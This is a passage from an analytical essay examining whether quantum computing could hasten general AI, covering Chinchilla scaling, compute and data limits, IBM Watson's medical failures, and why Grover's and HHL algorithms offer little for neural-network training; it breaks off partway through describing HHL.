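N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the data.

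Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token of text, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must train a larger model on less text. Earlier researchers had advised that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by about 3.2 times, which keeps the ratio at roughly 20 tokens per weight. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as an earlier model four times its size. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, so dividing the same compute differently between model size and data had improved results without new hardware.

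The original constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the published formula even less accurate. Their corrected values are E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366.

With these values, the second term for Chinchilla is 0.081 and the third is 0.075, giving a total loss of about 1.97. If a developer uses ten times more compute to make both N and D 3.2 times larger, the two terms fall to 0.055 and 0.049, and the loss falls to about 1.92. This removes about a third of the avoidable loss, but less than 3% of the total. The typical probability of the correct token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%. Because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, this small increase means that the larger model gives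 the correct text of a 100-token passage a probability nearly 200 times higher.

A faster computer helps much less if the developer has no more text to train on. The third term stays at 0.075 however large the model becomes, so even an infinitely large model would still have nearly half of Chinchilla's avoidable loss.

The formula has held up reasonably well as a practical guide. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the model sizes in the original paper were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that this barely affects the 20-to-1 ratio. However, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that the formula often fits much worse than other methods and lacks theoretical support. It summarizes measurements, so nobody can be sure it holds for models thousands of times larger. The ratio gives the lowest loss for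 a fixed training budget, but many developers deliberately train small models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

The formula's main limitation for the convergence argument is that it predicts loss, and nobody knows what level of loss, if any, would correspond to general AI.

### How fast compute is growing, and what could slow it

The most widely used figures on compute come from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI development. According to its *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval, four- to sixfold), or roughly 10,000-fold in total. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

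Most of this growth comes from spending more money. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these give 5.2-fold growth a year, which roughly accounts for the whole trend. Developers have used the money to run more chips at once and for longer.

Both of these have limits. Epoch AI estimates that the length of training runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because better chips and methods become available while a run is under way. If the current trend continues, training runs will reach nine months around 2027.

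Money could become a problem soon afterwards. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power each year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute only tripled in 2025. Leading developers can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips, and the five richest probably had less than half of the total at the end of 2025. Once they can no longer increase their share, fourfold growth would require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. The article argues that this would be feasible only if AI had begun to dramatically accelerate economic growth. It doesn't predict that progress would otherwise stop, since chips would still improve and developers would keep adding them.

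Electricity is the main physical limit. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, and that power would run short before chips did. Such a run would take 5,000 times as much computation as Meta's Llama 3.1, which needed 16,000 chips and 27 megawatts. But Epoch expected chips to become four times more energy-efficient, less precise number formats to halve the power needed, and runs to last three times longer. Together these changes would cut power by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much as Llama 3.1, or around 6 gigawatts.

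No single site has that much power yet. The largest data centres are now approaching one gigawatt, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, it would pass 6 gigawatts in a little over two years. The International Energy Agency is tracking 93 large AI sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Their combined capacity rose from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in two years and should reach 50 when they are complete. The agency considers electricity grids a significant bottleneck, because transmission lines can take several times longer to build than power plants. The sites are also getting slower to build. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, but very large sites typically take one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow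 down due to increasing lead times*.

Compute is scarce, and developers are paying enormous sums for more of it. But a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 400 times larger than Grok 4's and would use only ordinary chips. Quantum computers would have to offer a benefit beyond that increase.

### Converting a speedup into years

The growth rate of compute can be used to express a quantum speedup as time saved. If compute grows by a factor *g* each year, a one-off gain of *K* is worth *t* = ln *K* / ln *g* years of ordinary growth, since *gᵗ* = *K*. With fivefold annual growth, hardware that made training ten times faster would be worth about 1.4 years, and hardware that made it a thousand times faster about 4.3 years.

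A quantum gain is worth more if ordinary compute grows more slowly. The table compares the current trend with two slower ones. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year. If developers stopped increasing their spending and only benefited from better chips, compute would grow 1.49 times a year.

| One-off gain | Compute grows 5× a year | Compute grows 2.5× a year | Compute grows 1.49× a year |
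|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 9 months | 1.7 years |
| 10 | 1.4 years | 2.5 years | 5.8 years |
| 1,000 | 4.3 years | 7.5 years | 17 years |

Someone who expects the expansion of ordinary data centres to stall therefore has more reason to care about quantum computing than someone who expects it to continue.

The conversion rests on strong assumptions. The biggest is that general AI arrives when the largest training run reaches a certain size, whatever else happens. It also assumes that data keep pace with compute, that spending on quantum computers doesn't reduce spending on ordinary ones, and that K already allows for the price of the quantum hardware. The gain also has to come early enough, because a thousandfold gain that arrives one year before general AI would have come anyway can save at most one year.

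The assumption that quantum computing would give a one-off gain is unfair to it, because the gain might keep growing. Quantum speedups generally increase with the size of the problem, and quantum hardware should improve too. Suppose that general AI needs 1,000 times more compute than today. If compute grew fivefold a year, reaching that level would take 4.3 years. If quantum computers doubled the effective growth rate to tenfold a year, it would take three years. Advocates of this argument should say how fast the quantum advantage would grow and from what date.

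### When only part of the work gets faster

A quantum computer is unlikely to speed up everything that happens during training. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If a fraction *p* of the running time becomes K times faster, the whole job becomes faster by this factor:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/K)

How much of the work a quantum speedup covers often matters more than the size of the speedup. If half of the work became a thousand times faster, the other half would take as long as before, so the whole would run just under twice as fast. Even an infinite speedup of that half couldn't more than double the overall speed, which equals about five months of progress if computation grows fivefold a year. If 90% of the work became a thousand times faster, the whole would run about 10 times as fast, equal to 1.4 years of growth.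 At 99%, it would run about 91 times as fast, equal to 2.8 years.

AI companies use only a small part of their compute to train final models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, producing artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The share for final runs was 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. If a quantum computer made OpenAI's final runs free and changed nothing else, OpenAI's total R&D compute spending would fall only by a factor of about 1.1, which is worth about three weeks.

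Three weeks is probably too low, because Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays the same. A company whose final runs took almost no time would train much larger models. Its experiments would be as slow as before, so it would know less about how to train these models well, but they could still be much better. The limit of 2 in the earlier example is harder to escape. If a quantum computer speeds up only half of the work inside a training run, the other half still grows as the run gets larger.

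### Whether quantum computing could supply new methods

The discussion so far treats quantum computing as a faster way to do what AI developers already do. Quantum computing would matter much more if it also gave them new ideas about how to build intelligent systems. Sevilla and Moreno (2019) argue in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research* that it probably won't. Their paper is mainly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but they say the same reasoning applies to making AI more capable.

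Sevilla and Moreno start from how research tends to develop. First somebody formulates a problem precisely, then others find solutions in theory, then they write slow working programs and finally practical ones. Computer chess followed this path from Claude Shannon's paper of 1950 to the defeat of the world champion in 1997. Sevilla and Moreno observe that quantum computing has so far helped only in the later stages, by providing efficient solutions to problems already formulated. They know of no case in which it helped anyone formulate a problem. They therefore recommend thinking of a quantum computer as a "black box accelerator", which gives the same answers as an ordinary computer but sometimes gets them much sooner.

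This fits the mathematics, since an ordinary computer could eventually solve any problem that a quantum computer can. The historical evidence is weaker. Researchers in 2019 had only tiny quantum computers, so they had had little chance to discover anything by accident. Sevilla and Moreno call their own article exploratory and acknowledge that quantum computing has occasionally inspired new kinds of algorithm.

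A more serious objection is that faster hardware is one of the ways AI researchers get new ideas. The spending figures from Denain and Wu reflect how heavily machine learning relies on trial and error. If experiments became a hundred times cheaper, researchers could test ideas that are now too expensive or too unlikely to succeed. Sevilla and Moreno partly accept this. They expect quantum speedups to make practical some algorithms that people had dismissed as too slow, and ask whether cheap compute might let developers search blindly for a design that works instead of working one out from first principles. Gabor and colleagues cite the AI researcher Richard Sutton to support a similar view, that AI will probably always depend heavily on raw computing power.

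The objection is correct that an accelerator can lead to new methods. But this gives quantum computing no special role, because ordinary chips have been accelerating experiments for decades. A quantum computer would help researchers find methods by trial only if it sped up the trials. Most of these trials are smaller training runs, and a quantum computer's advantage tends to be smallest on small problems.

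### Whether scale is enough

People who expect scaling to lead to general AI point out that loss has fallen predictably as compute has grown, and that models have gained abilities nobody programmed. In 2019, GPT-2 could barely write a coherent page, and by 2023 GPT-4 could solve difficult problems. In a 2024 forecast, Epoch suggested that another jump of the same size was possible by 2030 if companies were willing to pay for it. But that would still be far from general AI, because loss can keep falling for years without models becoming able to do every kind of intellectual work.

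Results from 2025 and 2026 show that AI progress on ordinary hardware has sped up. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Models without this feature improved by about 6 points a year. Customers have noticed the difference, particularly in programming and in tasks that models carry out in many steps by themselves. Epoch reports that the annualized revenue of Anthropic, one of the leading developers, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The leading developers made this progress mostly with ordinary chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon.

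Both sides can cite these results. Training compute had been growing at about the same rate since 2020, so the faster progress seems to have come from a change of method. That suggests the date of general AI depends on ideas at least as much as on compute. But reasoning models use a lot of compute in both training and answering, and they start from large language models that earlier scaling made possible.

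GPT-5 is similarly ambiguous evidence. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's initial training on text than for its predecessor's, and the press declared scaling dead. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, disagreed, and researchers at Epoch expected the then-unreleased GPT-6 to resume the trend of increasing compute. Companies may have been waiting for larger data centres, in which case the pause is evidence that compute was the bottleneck.

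The critics think more compute won't help because the models are learning the wrong thing. The best known is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He argues, among other things, that language models accumulate errors because they write one token at a time. If each token has a 1% chance of taking the answer off course, a 100-token answer stays on course with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and a 1,000-token answer almost never does. This assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, but reasoning models often notice and correct their errors. Companies also pay for long programming tasks, which they probably wouldn't do if nearly all of them failed.

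LeCun's other main argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that text leaves out most of what people and animals know about how the world works, which they learn by watching it and acting in it. High scores on mathematics and programming tests don't refute this, because people write those subjects down most completely. But general AI has to do intellectual work, and it is unclear how much of that work depends on this kind of knowledge.

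If he is right, training language models a thousand times faster on a quantum computer would not bring general AI any closer. He favors systems that learn from video and other observations to predict what will happen next, and that use those predictions to plan. Such systems would also need a great deal of compute, so faster hardware could still help to develop them. But until somebody found a design that worked, compute wouldn't determine when general AI arrived, and nobody could estimate how many years a speedup would save.

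## What large datasets add, and whether they are running out

The first premise of the convergence argument concerns data as well as compute. Large datasets have contributed a great deal to AI's progress, but developers may use up the public supply of human-written text within a few years. Whether a quantum computer could help depends on whether a developer has too little data, too much to store, or plenty of the wrong kind.

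### From labelled photographs to the web

In 2009, a group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li released ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into categories by people hired online. It grew to about 14 million images. In a yearly competition, entrants trained programs on 1.2 million of them, and the programs then had five guesses to name the object in each new photograph. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won with a neural network that failed on 15.3% of the new photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. The network mostly used methods from the 1980s, but it had far more labelled examples to learn from and two graphics cards to process them.

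ImageNet could only grow as fast as people could label photographs. Text for language models needs no labels, so their training sets could grow much faster. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens in 2020, and Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) found that training sets for language models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2010. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025, which matches another year of growth at that rate. The leading American developers no longer publish the size of their training sets.

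### Why each gain takes several times more data

In the corrected Chinchilla formula, limited training text adds B/Dᵇ to a model's loss, where D is the number of tokens, B is a constant and b is 0.366. Halving this term takes about 6.6 times as much text (2^(1/0.366)).

If the formula still holds for training sets this large, the term is about 0.031 at 15 trillion tokens. Halving it takes 100 trillion tokens, and halving it again takes 660 trillion. A third halving takes 4,400 trillion, more than Villalobos and colleagues' central estimate for the entire web, including the parts that search engines can't reach. Each halving also lowers the loss by less than the one before, from 0.016 for the first to 0.004 for the third.

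Loss is an average over all text, so it can hide improvements on rare subjects. If a topic appears on one page in a million, a model that learns it well will have almost the same average loss, but may be much more useful to someone who asks about that topic.

### How much text there is

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the supply from the size of Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages (95% confidence interval, 100 billion to 1.2 trillion). An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, which implies a total of roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their own simulation, which allows for the uncertainty in each figure, has a median of 510 trillion and an interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

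They then made two corrections that nearly cancel out. Much of the web is spam or other poor text, and they judged that developers could use only 10% to 40% of what remains after duplicates are removed. But a model can read the good text several times, which they treated as equivalent to having three to five times as much text. Keeping about a fifth of the tokens and multiplying by about four, near the middle of each range, gives a usable stock of around 400 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, where the researchers worked, puts it at about 300 trillion, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

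They project that the largest training sets will reach the size of this stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. If developers keep training on more text than the 20-to-1 ratio recommends, this would happen about a year earlier.

Although the size of the data stock is very uncertain, the range of dates is narrow because demand grows so quickly. In 2024, Semafor quoted Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, as saying that the amount of data on the internet grows by about 7% a year. Training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, so even a stock ten times larger would last only about two and a half years longer.

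The forecast has already changed once. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026. Fortune (2024) explained that developers had since learned to use their data better, partly by training on the same sources several times. Researchers had also found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than hand-picked collections, so the supply of good text was larger than it had seemed.

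Developers could run short of text before they run short of electricity. Epoch AI thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be possible by 2030. At 20 tokens per weight, that run would need about 820 trillion tokens, roughly twice the usable stock. But the Chinchilla formula implies that training without the missing half would raise the loss by only about 0.002. Running out of text would therefore slow progress gradually, as developers gained less and less from making text models larger, and would give them more reason to look for other kinds of training.

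### What developers do instead

Paying people to write more would be too expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Private messages and closed social networks hold more text than the open web, but using all of it would seriously violate people's privacy and delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

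Repeating data is the simplest alternative. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 in which repetition made up for losing up to three-quarters of the text, which means reading the remaining quarter four times. Further passes help less and less, because the model begins to memorize the wording. In 2025, while developing its Kimi K2 model, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tested rewording the text instead. A model got 23.8% of questions right on a test of factual knowledge after reading the same passages ten times, and 28.9% after reading ten different rewordings once each. The rewordings made the facts easier to learn without adding new ones.

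Rewording is a mild form of synthetic data, meaning training data that a model produces. Models can produce enormous amounts of text. OpenAI's were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Alibaba says it used earlier models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, and code for Qwen3.

When models train on text written by earlier models, each generation may lose some of what people know. Suppose an expression occurs once in a million sentences, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 100,000 sentences to train its successor. The expression has about a 90% chance of never appearing in them. If it doesn't appear, the successor can't learn it, and neither can any later model that trains only on its predecessor's writing. Repeating this process makes the text increasingly uniform and unrealistic. Mixing in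 human text reduces the problem, so synthetic data can supplement human writing more easily than replace it.

Models can learn more from their own output if something checks it. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a program tests the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model this way without giving it any worked solutions by people. The share of problems the model solved in a single attempt on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

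Researchers disagree about how much of this is new ability. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found in 2025 that, with hundreds of attempts per problem, models solved at least as many problems before such training as after it. That would mean the training mostly helps models reliably find solutions they could already find occasionally. But researchers at Nvidia, who trained for much longer, reported problems that only the trained model could solve. Either way, the reasoning models behind the faster progress of 2025 and 2026 depend heavily on this training.

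This is the most favourable development for the convergence argument, because reinforcement learning partly turns a shortage of data into a shortage of compute. A faster machine would make more attempts in the same time. But it would have to be faster at running a language model, and people would still have to supply problems whose answers a program can check. Such problems are easy to supply in mathematics and programming but much harder in fields like medicine, as IBM discovered with Watson.

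### Watson's success on television and failure in medicine

IBM's Watson, the best-known example of what the company called cognitive computing, came from an earlier attempt to combine several technologies to achieve what none could alone. *Building Watson*, NSF's summary of a lecture by lead researcher David Ferrucci, describes a plan to integrate language processing, information retrieval, machine learning, reasoning and massively parallel computation. The test was *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show with difficult clues on almost any subject.

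*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) explains how the system worked. For each clue, Watson searched a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works. This produced several hundred candidate answers, which a quick filter cut to about a hundred. Watson then retrieved passages about each candidate, and more than 50 programs scored how well the evidence fitted the clue. For a clue about who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the two leading candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes. A program that compared dates ruled out Thoreau, who lived in the nineteenth century. Finally, a ranking model combined the scores into a confidence level for each answer. IBM had trained this model on questions with known answers to determine how much weight to give each scorer. Watson pressed the buzzer only if its confidence was high enough.

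The combination made Watson far more accurate than IBM's previous question-answering system, which got only 13% of *Jeopardy!* clues right. By 2010, Watson could attempt 70% of the clues and get about 85% of those right. Hardware was also essential, because a single processor needed two hours per question, while 2,500 processor cores needed only three to five seconds. The team also ran more than 5,500 experiments to find out which methods helped. These averaged 2,000 processor-hours each and would have taken over 1,200 years on one processor. Ferrucci (2013) recalls that Watson soundly beat two human champions in January 2011.

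IBM then turned to medicine. According to a business-school case study by Vuori (2023), senior managers and the media claimed that Watson would soon diagnose better than the sharpest doctors. *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine on the future role of the physician* reports that Watson for Oncology, IBM's main product for cancer care, had taken in nearly 15 million pages of medical text by the end of 2015. An IBM sales representative said it could even find new approaches to treatment.

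But the treatment advice came entirely from doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering, rather than from those pages, according to *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the medical news site STAT carried in Scientific American. The doctors taught the system which treatments they preferred, and it didn't learn from whether patients lived or died. STAT later obtained internal IBM documents and described them in *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018). Doctors had trained Watson on invented patients, 635 for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer. In one case, Watson recommended a drug that can cause fatal bleeding for a man who was already bleeding severely. The hospital believed this was a test, not a real patient, and the documents didn't mention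 any harm to patients.

The hospital invented patients because real cases go out of date. Its lead trainer, Mark Kris, told STAT that one conference presentation had changed the treatment guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer within a week. Old records would have taught Watson the old treatment. BigDATAwire (2021) also quotes Kris as saying that what doctors take from a study may not be its main point, so finding statistical patterns in the literature would not reproduce their judgement.

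A separate project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston cost more than $60 million before the hospital shelved it. Its leader, Lynda Chin, said Watson struggled with the abbreviations and errors in medical records. The greater obstacle was a lack of patients to learn from. A hospital might have 10,000 patients with lung cancer, which is too few once a researcher divides them by type of tumour, treatment and outcome.

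IBM said in 2018 that 230 hospitals used Watson for Oncology. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of the system. Its advice matched that of doctors in 23% to 96% of cases, and agreement was generally lower where patients had limited access to the treatments it recommended. Even perfect agreement would not have shown that Watson could improve on doctors' advice. In 2022, IBM agreed to sell most of its health data business to an investment firm.

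A faster processor would have solved almost none of these problems. *Jeopardy!* had thousands of old clues with known answers, so the team could measure every change to the system and keep what helped. In cancer care, the right answer is often unknown, and the records that might reveal it are scattered, hard to read or out of date. It therefore makes sense to check what limits a combination of technologies before adding another.

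Watson's failure is weaker evidence about what AI can do in medicine today. Language models learn many skills from general text that IBM's engineers had to build one by one, and they handle doctors' shorthand much better. IBM also sold the product before testing it properly, which was a business decision, not a limit of the technology. But a modern model would still need records of outcomes for enough similar patients on each treatment.

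### What a quantum computer could do about data

Spiropulu and Neven suggest that Quantum AI might help with machine learning's growing demand for data. *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a 2025 paper by Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford University, examines how far unlimited computation could make up for a shortage of data. The researchers trained models on a fixed set of 200 million tokens using increasing amounts of computation, through repeated passes, much larger models, and averages over many models. By extending the trend, they estimated that with unlimited compute these methods would need about a fifth as much data as the standard approach for the same result. If that held for the largest models, it would remove about 45% of the loss that comes from limited text. This is a substantial gain, but more than half of that loss would remain even with an infinitely fast computer.

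More computation can replace data entirely when the rules of a task are fully known. DeepMind's AlphaZero could learn chess and Go solely by playing against itself because the rules determine who wins. But computation cannot recover a fact about the world that the data neither record nor imply.

A quantum computer might instead learn from fewer examples, but the possible savings are strictly limited for ordinary data such as text and photographs. Srinivasan Arunachalam and Ronald de Wolf proved in 2017 that if a quantum learner must succeed however the examples are distributed, it needs as many as an ordinary learner, up to a constant factor, even if the examples arrive in superposition. Quantum learners can do better when the distribution is known and has a convenient form, which is not true of human writing. Spiropulu and Neven describe a 2022 experiment in which a quantum processor needed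 exponentially fewer examples, but the data were quantum states. Such states might one day come from quantum sensors.

Spiropulu and Neven see a quantum advantage for data too large to store, because a quantum memory could summarize a stream of samples in very few qubits. It remains an open question whether anyone could load the data fast enough. The training text for language models is small enough to store. At four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens take up 60 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives, and all the usable text on the indexed web would take up only about 400 terabytes. The memory that limits AI systems is the fast memory next to the processor, which holds the model's weights while it runs. Better candidates for a quantum memory are scientific instruments such as the Large Hadron Collider, which produces so many collisions that physicists discard nearly all the measurements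 within a fraction of a second.

A faster processor cannot make up for the wrong kind of data. Quantum simulation could supply missing data about molecules and materials. It could not supply data on how thousands of cancer patients would respond to each treatment, or the everyday physical experience that LeCun thinks language models lack. Somebody would have to collect those data from the world.

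## Which learning computations a quantum computer speeds up

The second premise of the convergence argument is that quantum computers speed up the computations used to train and run AI models. Most claims of such a speedup rest on two algorithms. Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm gives a quadratic speedup on a very wide range of problems. The HHL algorithm, named after Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd, gives an exponential speedup for solving linear equations, but only under strict conditions. Neither algorithm is well suited to the multiplications that make up most of a neural network's computation.

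### How Grover's algorithm finds the right answer

Suppose there are N candidates, one of them is right, and the only way to find it is to apply a test. Grover's algorithm starts with an equal superposition, in which every candidate has amplitude 1/√N. It then repeats two operations:

1. An oracle query applies the test in superposition and reverses the sign of the right candidate's amplitude.
2. A reflection replaces every amplitude *a* with 2 × (the average amplitude) − *a*.

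With four candidates, every amplitude starts at ½. The query changes the right candidate's amplitude to −½, which lowers the average to ¼. The reflection then turns the three wrong amplitudes into 2 × ¼ − ½ = 0 and the right one into 2 × ¼ + ½ = 1. One query therefore finds the answer with certainty, while an ordinary search needs 2.25 tests on average.

With more candidates, each round moves less amplitude. In the earlier search among about a million (2²⁰), the right answer's amplitude starts at 1/1,024 and grows to about 3/1,024 after one round and 5/1,024 after two. The state is like an arrow that starts almost at right angles to the answer and turns towards it by the same small angle each round. If θ is the angle whose sine is 1/√N, the right answer's amplitude after *k* rounds is sin((2k + 1)θ). This reaches 1 after about π√N/4 rounds, which gives the figure of about 800 for that search.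 The arrow keeps turning after that, so running the algorithm for twice as long makes the right answer very unlikely again.

In 1997 Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved that every quantum algorithm for this problem needs on the order of √N queries. They first consider running the algorithm with a test that no candidate passes. The squared amplitudes in each query add up to at most 1, so the total over T queries is at most T. At least one of the N candidates therefore receives at most T/N in total. They then suppose that this candidate is the right answer. This changes the effect of each query on the algorithm's state by at most twice the amplitude on that candidate, and over T queries these changes add up to at most 2T/√N. If T is much smaller than √N, the final state is almost the same as if there were no right answer, so no measurement can reliably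 distinguish the two cases.

The proof treats the test as a black box, but a programmer usually knows how the test works, and an ordinary program can exploit that knowledge. *Opening the Black Box Inside Grover's Algorithm* (2023) argues that this rules out a general quantum advantage, and that anyone claiming an advantage has to show it case by case.

When blind search is far too slow to be practical, a quadratic speedup usually leaves it too slow, as neural-network training shows. A tiny network with 100 weights, each with 16 possible values, has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible settings. Grover's algorithm would need about 2²⁰⁰ rounds, which is more than 10⁶⁰, to find the best one. Gradient descent can find a good setting in a few thousand steps because it follows the slope of the error instead of searching blindly.

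### When a quadratic speedup pays off

Even where blind search is the best ordinary method, each quantum step takes much longer than an ordinary one. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) works out how much this matters. Suppose a quantum computer evaluates a function M times and an ordinary computer has to evaluate it M² times. If each evaluation takes time t_q on the quantum computer and t_c on the ordinary one, the total times are M × t_q and M² × t_c. These are equal when M = t_q/t_c, and both computers then take t_q²/t_c.

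If a quantum evaluation takes t_q = 10 milliseconds and an ordinary one takes t_c = 10⁻¹² seconds, which is realistic for a large parallel machine, a quadratic speedup breaks even after 10⁸ seconds, or about three years. The quantum computer is slower on every problem it can finish in less time than that. For a speedup of degree *d*, where the quantum computer needs M evaluations and the ordinary computer needs Mᵈ, the break-even time is t_q × (t_q/t_c)^(1/(d − 1)). A quartic (fourth-power) speedup would break even after about 20 seconds.

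Babbush and colleagues based their own figures on superconducting qubits with one error per thousand operations and on the surface code, the best-studied method of error correction. They estimated that a Toffoli gate, a three-qubit operation that carries out ordinary logic, would take 170 microseconds. A function that needs only 100 of these gates, far fewer than most useful functions, would take 17 milliseconds, compared with 33 nanoseconds on one ordinary processor core. A quantum computer with a quadratic speedup would break even with a single core after 2.4 hours, but with a thousand cores only after 100 days.

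They also examined a real algorithm, a quantum version of simulated annealing. Simulated annealing looks for a good solution by making random changes and accepting them more selectively over time. The table shows the break-even times for different speedups, although nobody expects more than a quadratic speedup for annealing.

| Speedup | 10 ms against 10⁻¹² s | 100 gates, against 1,000 cores | Simulated annealing, against a million-fold parallel speedup |
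|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 3 years | 100 days | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 17 minutes | 6.4 minutes | 40 days |
| Quartic | 22 seconds | 14 seconds | 4.9 hours |

Better error correction would help a lot, because the break-even time for a quadratic speedup depends on the square of t_q. If Toffoli gates were a hundred times faster, the break-even time would fall from 100 days to 15 minutes. For annealing against a thousandfold classical parallel speedup, it would fall from 880 years to 32 days.

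Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, made more generous assumptions. Their hypothetical quantum computer has 10,000 logical qubits, takes 10 microseconds per operation, and can connect any qubits and operate on all of them at once. They compared it with a single chip with as many transistors as Nvidia's A100, a graphics processor from 2020, and calculated how complicated the function could be if the quantum computer had to beat the chip within about two weeks. With a quadratic speedup, the function could contain only 0.2 multiplications of 16-bit numbers, which is less than one. A cubic speedup allows 45,800 and a quartic one 2.8 million.

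A language model with a billion weights needs about a billion multiplications to process a single token, hundreds of times more than even the quartic limit. Hoefler and colleagues list many current approaches to machine-learning training among the likely dead ends. The same limit makes Spiropulu and Neven's suggestion that a quantum AI could beat an ordinary one at chess or Go doubtful. The best programs for these games typically evaluate positions with neural networks, and a quadratic speedup allows too few operations per evaluation to run one.

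These conclusions are more credible because they come from Google and Microsoft, which build quantum computers. Neven is one of Babbush's co-authors. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) cites later analyses of brute-force search and code-breaking that reached similar conclusions. The main exception would be a function that an ordinary computer has to evaluate one operation at a time. But Hoefler and colleagues calculate that even in this extremely unrealistic case, a quadratic speedup would allow only several thousand multiplications.

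### Solving linear equations with HHL

An exponential speedup can overcome slow hardware much more easily. The HHL algorithm achieves one for linear equations, which are common in simpler kinds of machine learning. For example, fitting a linear model with N weights means solving N equations. They can be written as Ax = b, where the table of numbers A and the list b come from the data, and x is the list of weights.

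The algorithm relies on the eigenvectors of A, which are directions that A only stretches, each by a factor called its eigenvalue. To solve the equations, it splits b into parts along these directions and divides each part by its eigenvalue. For example, suppose A has rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), and b is (1, 0). A stretches the direction (1, 1) by 2 and the direction (1, −1) by 1. Since b is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), x is a quarter of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), which is (0.75, −0.25).

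HHL does the same thing in four stages:

1. *State preparation.* The computer prepares a state whose amplitudes are proportional to the entries of b. A billion entries fit into 30 qubits.
2. *Phase estimation.* The state evolves as if A described the energies of a physical system, which makes each part of b rotate at a speed set by its eigenvalue. Interference turns these speeds into numbers in a second group of qubits, so that each part carries a label with its eigenvalue.
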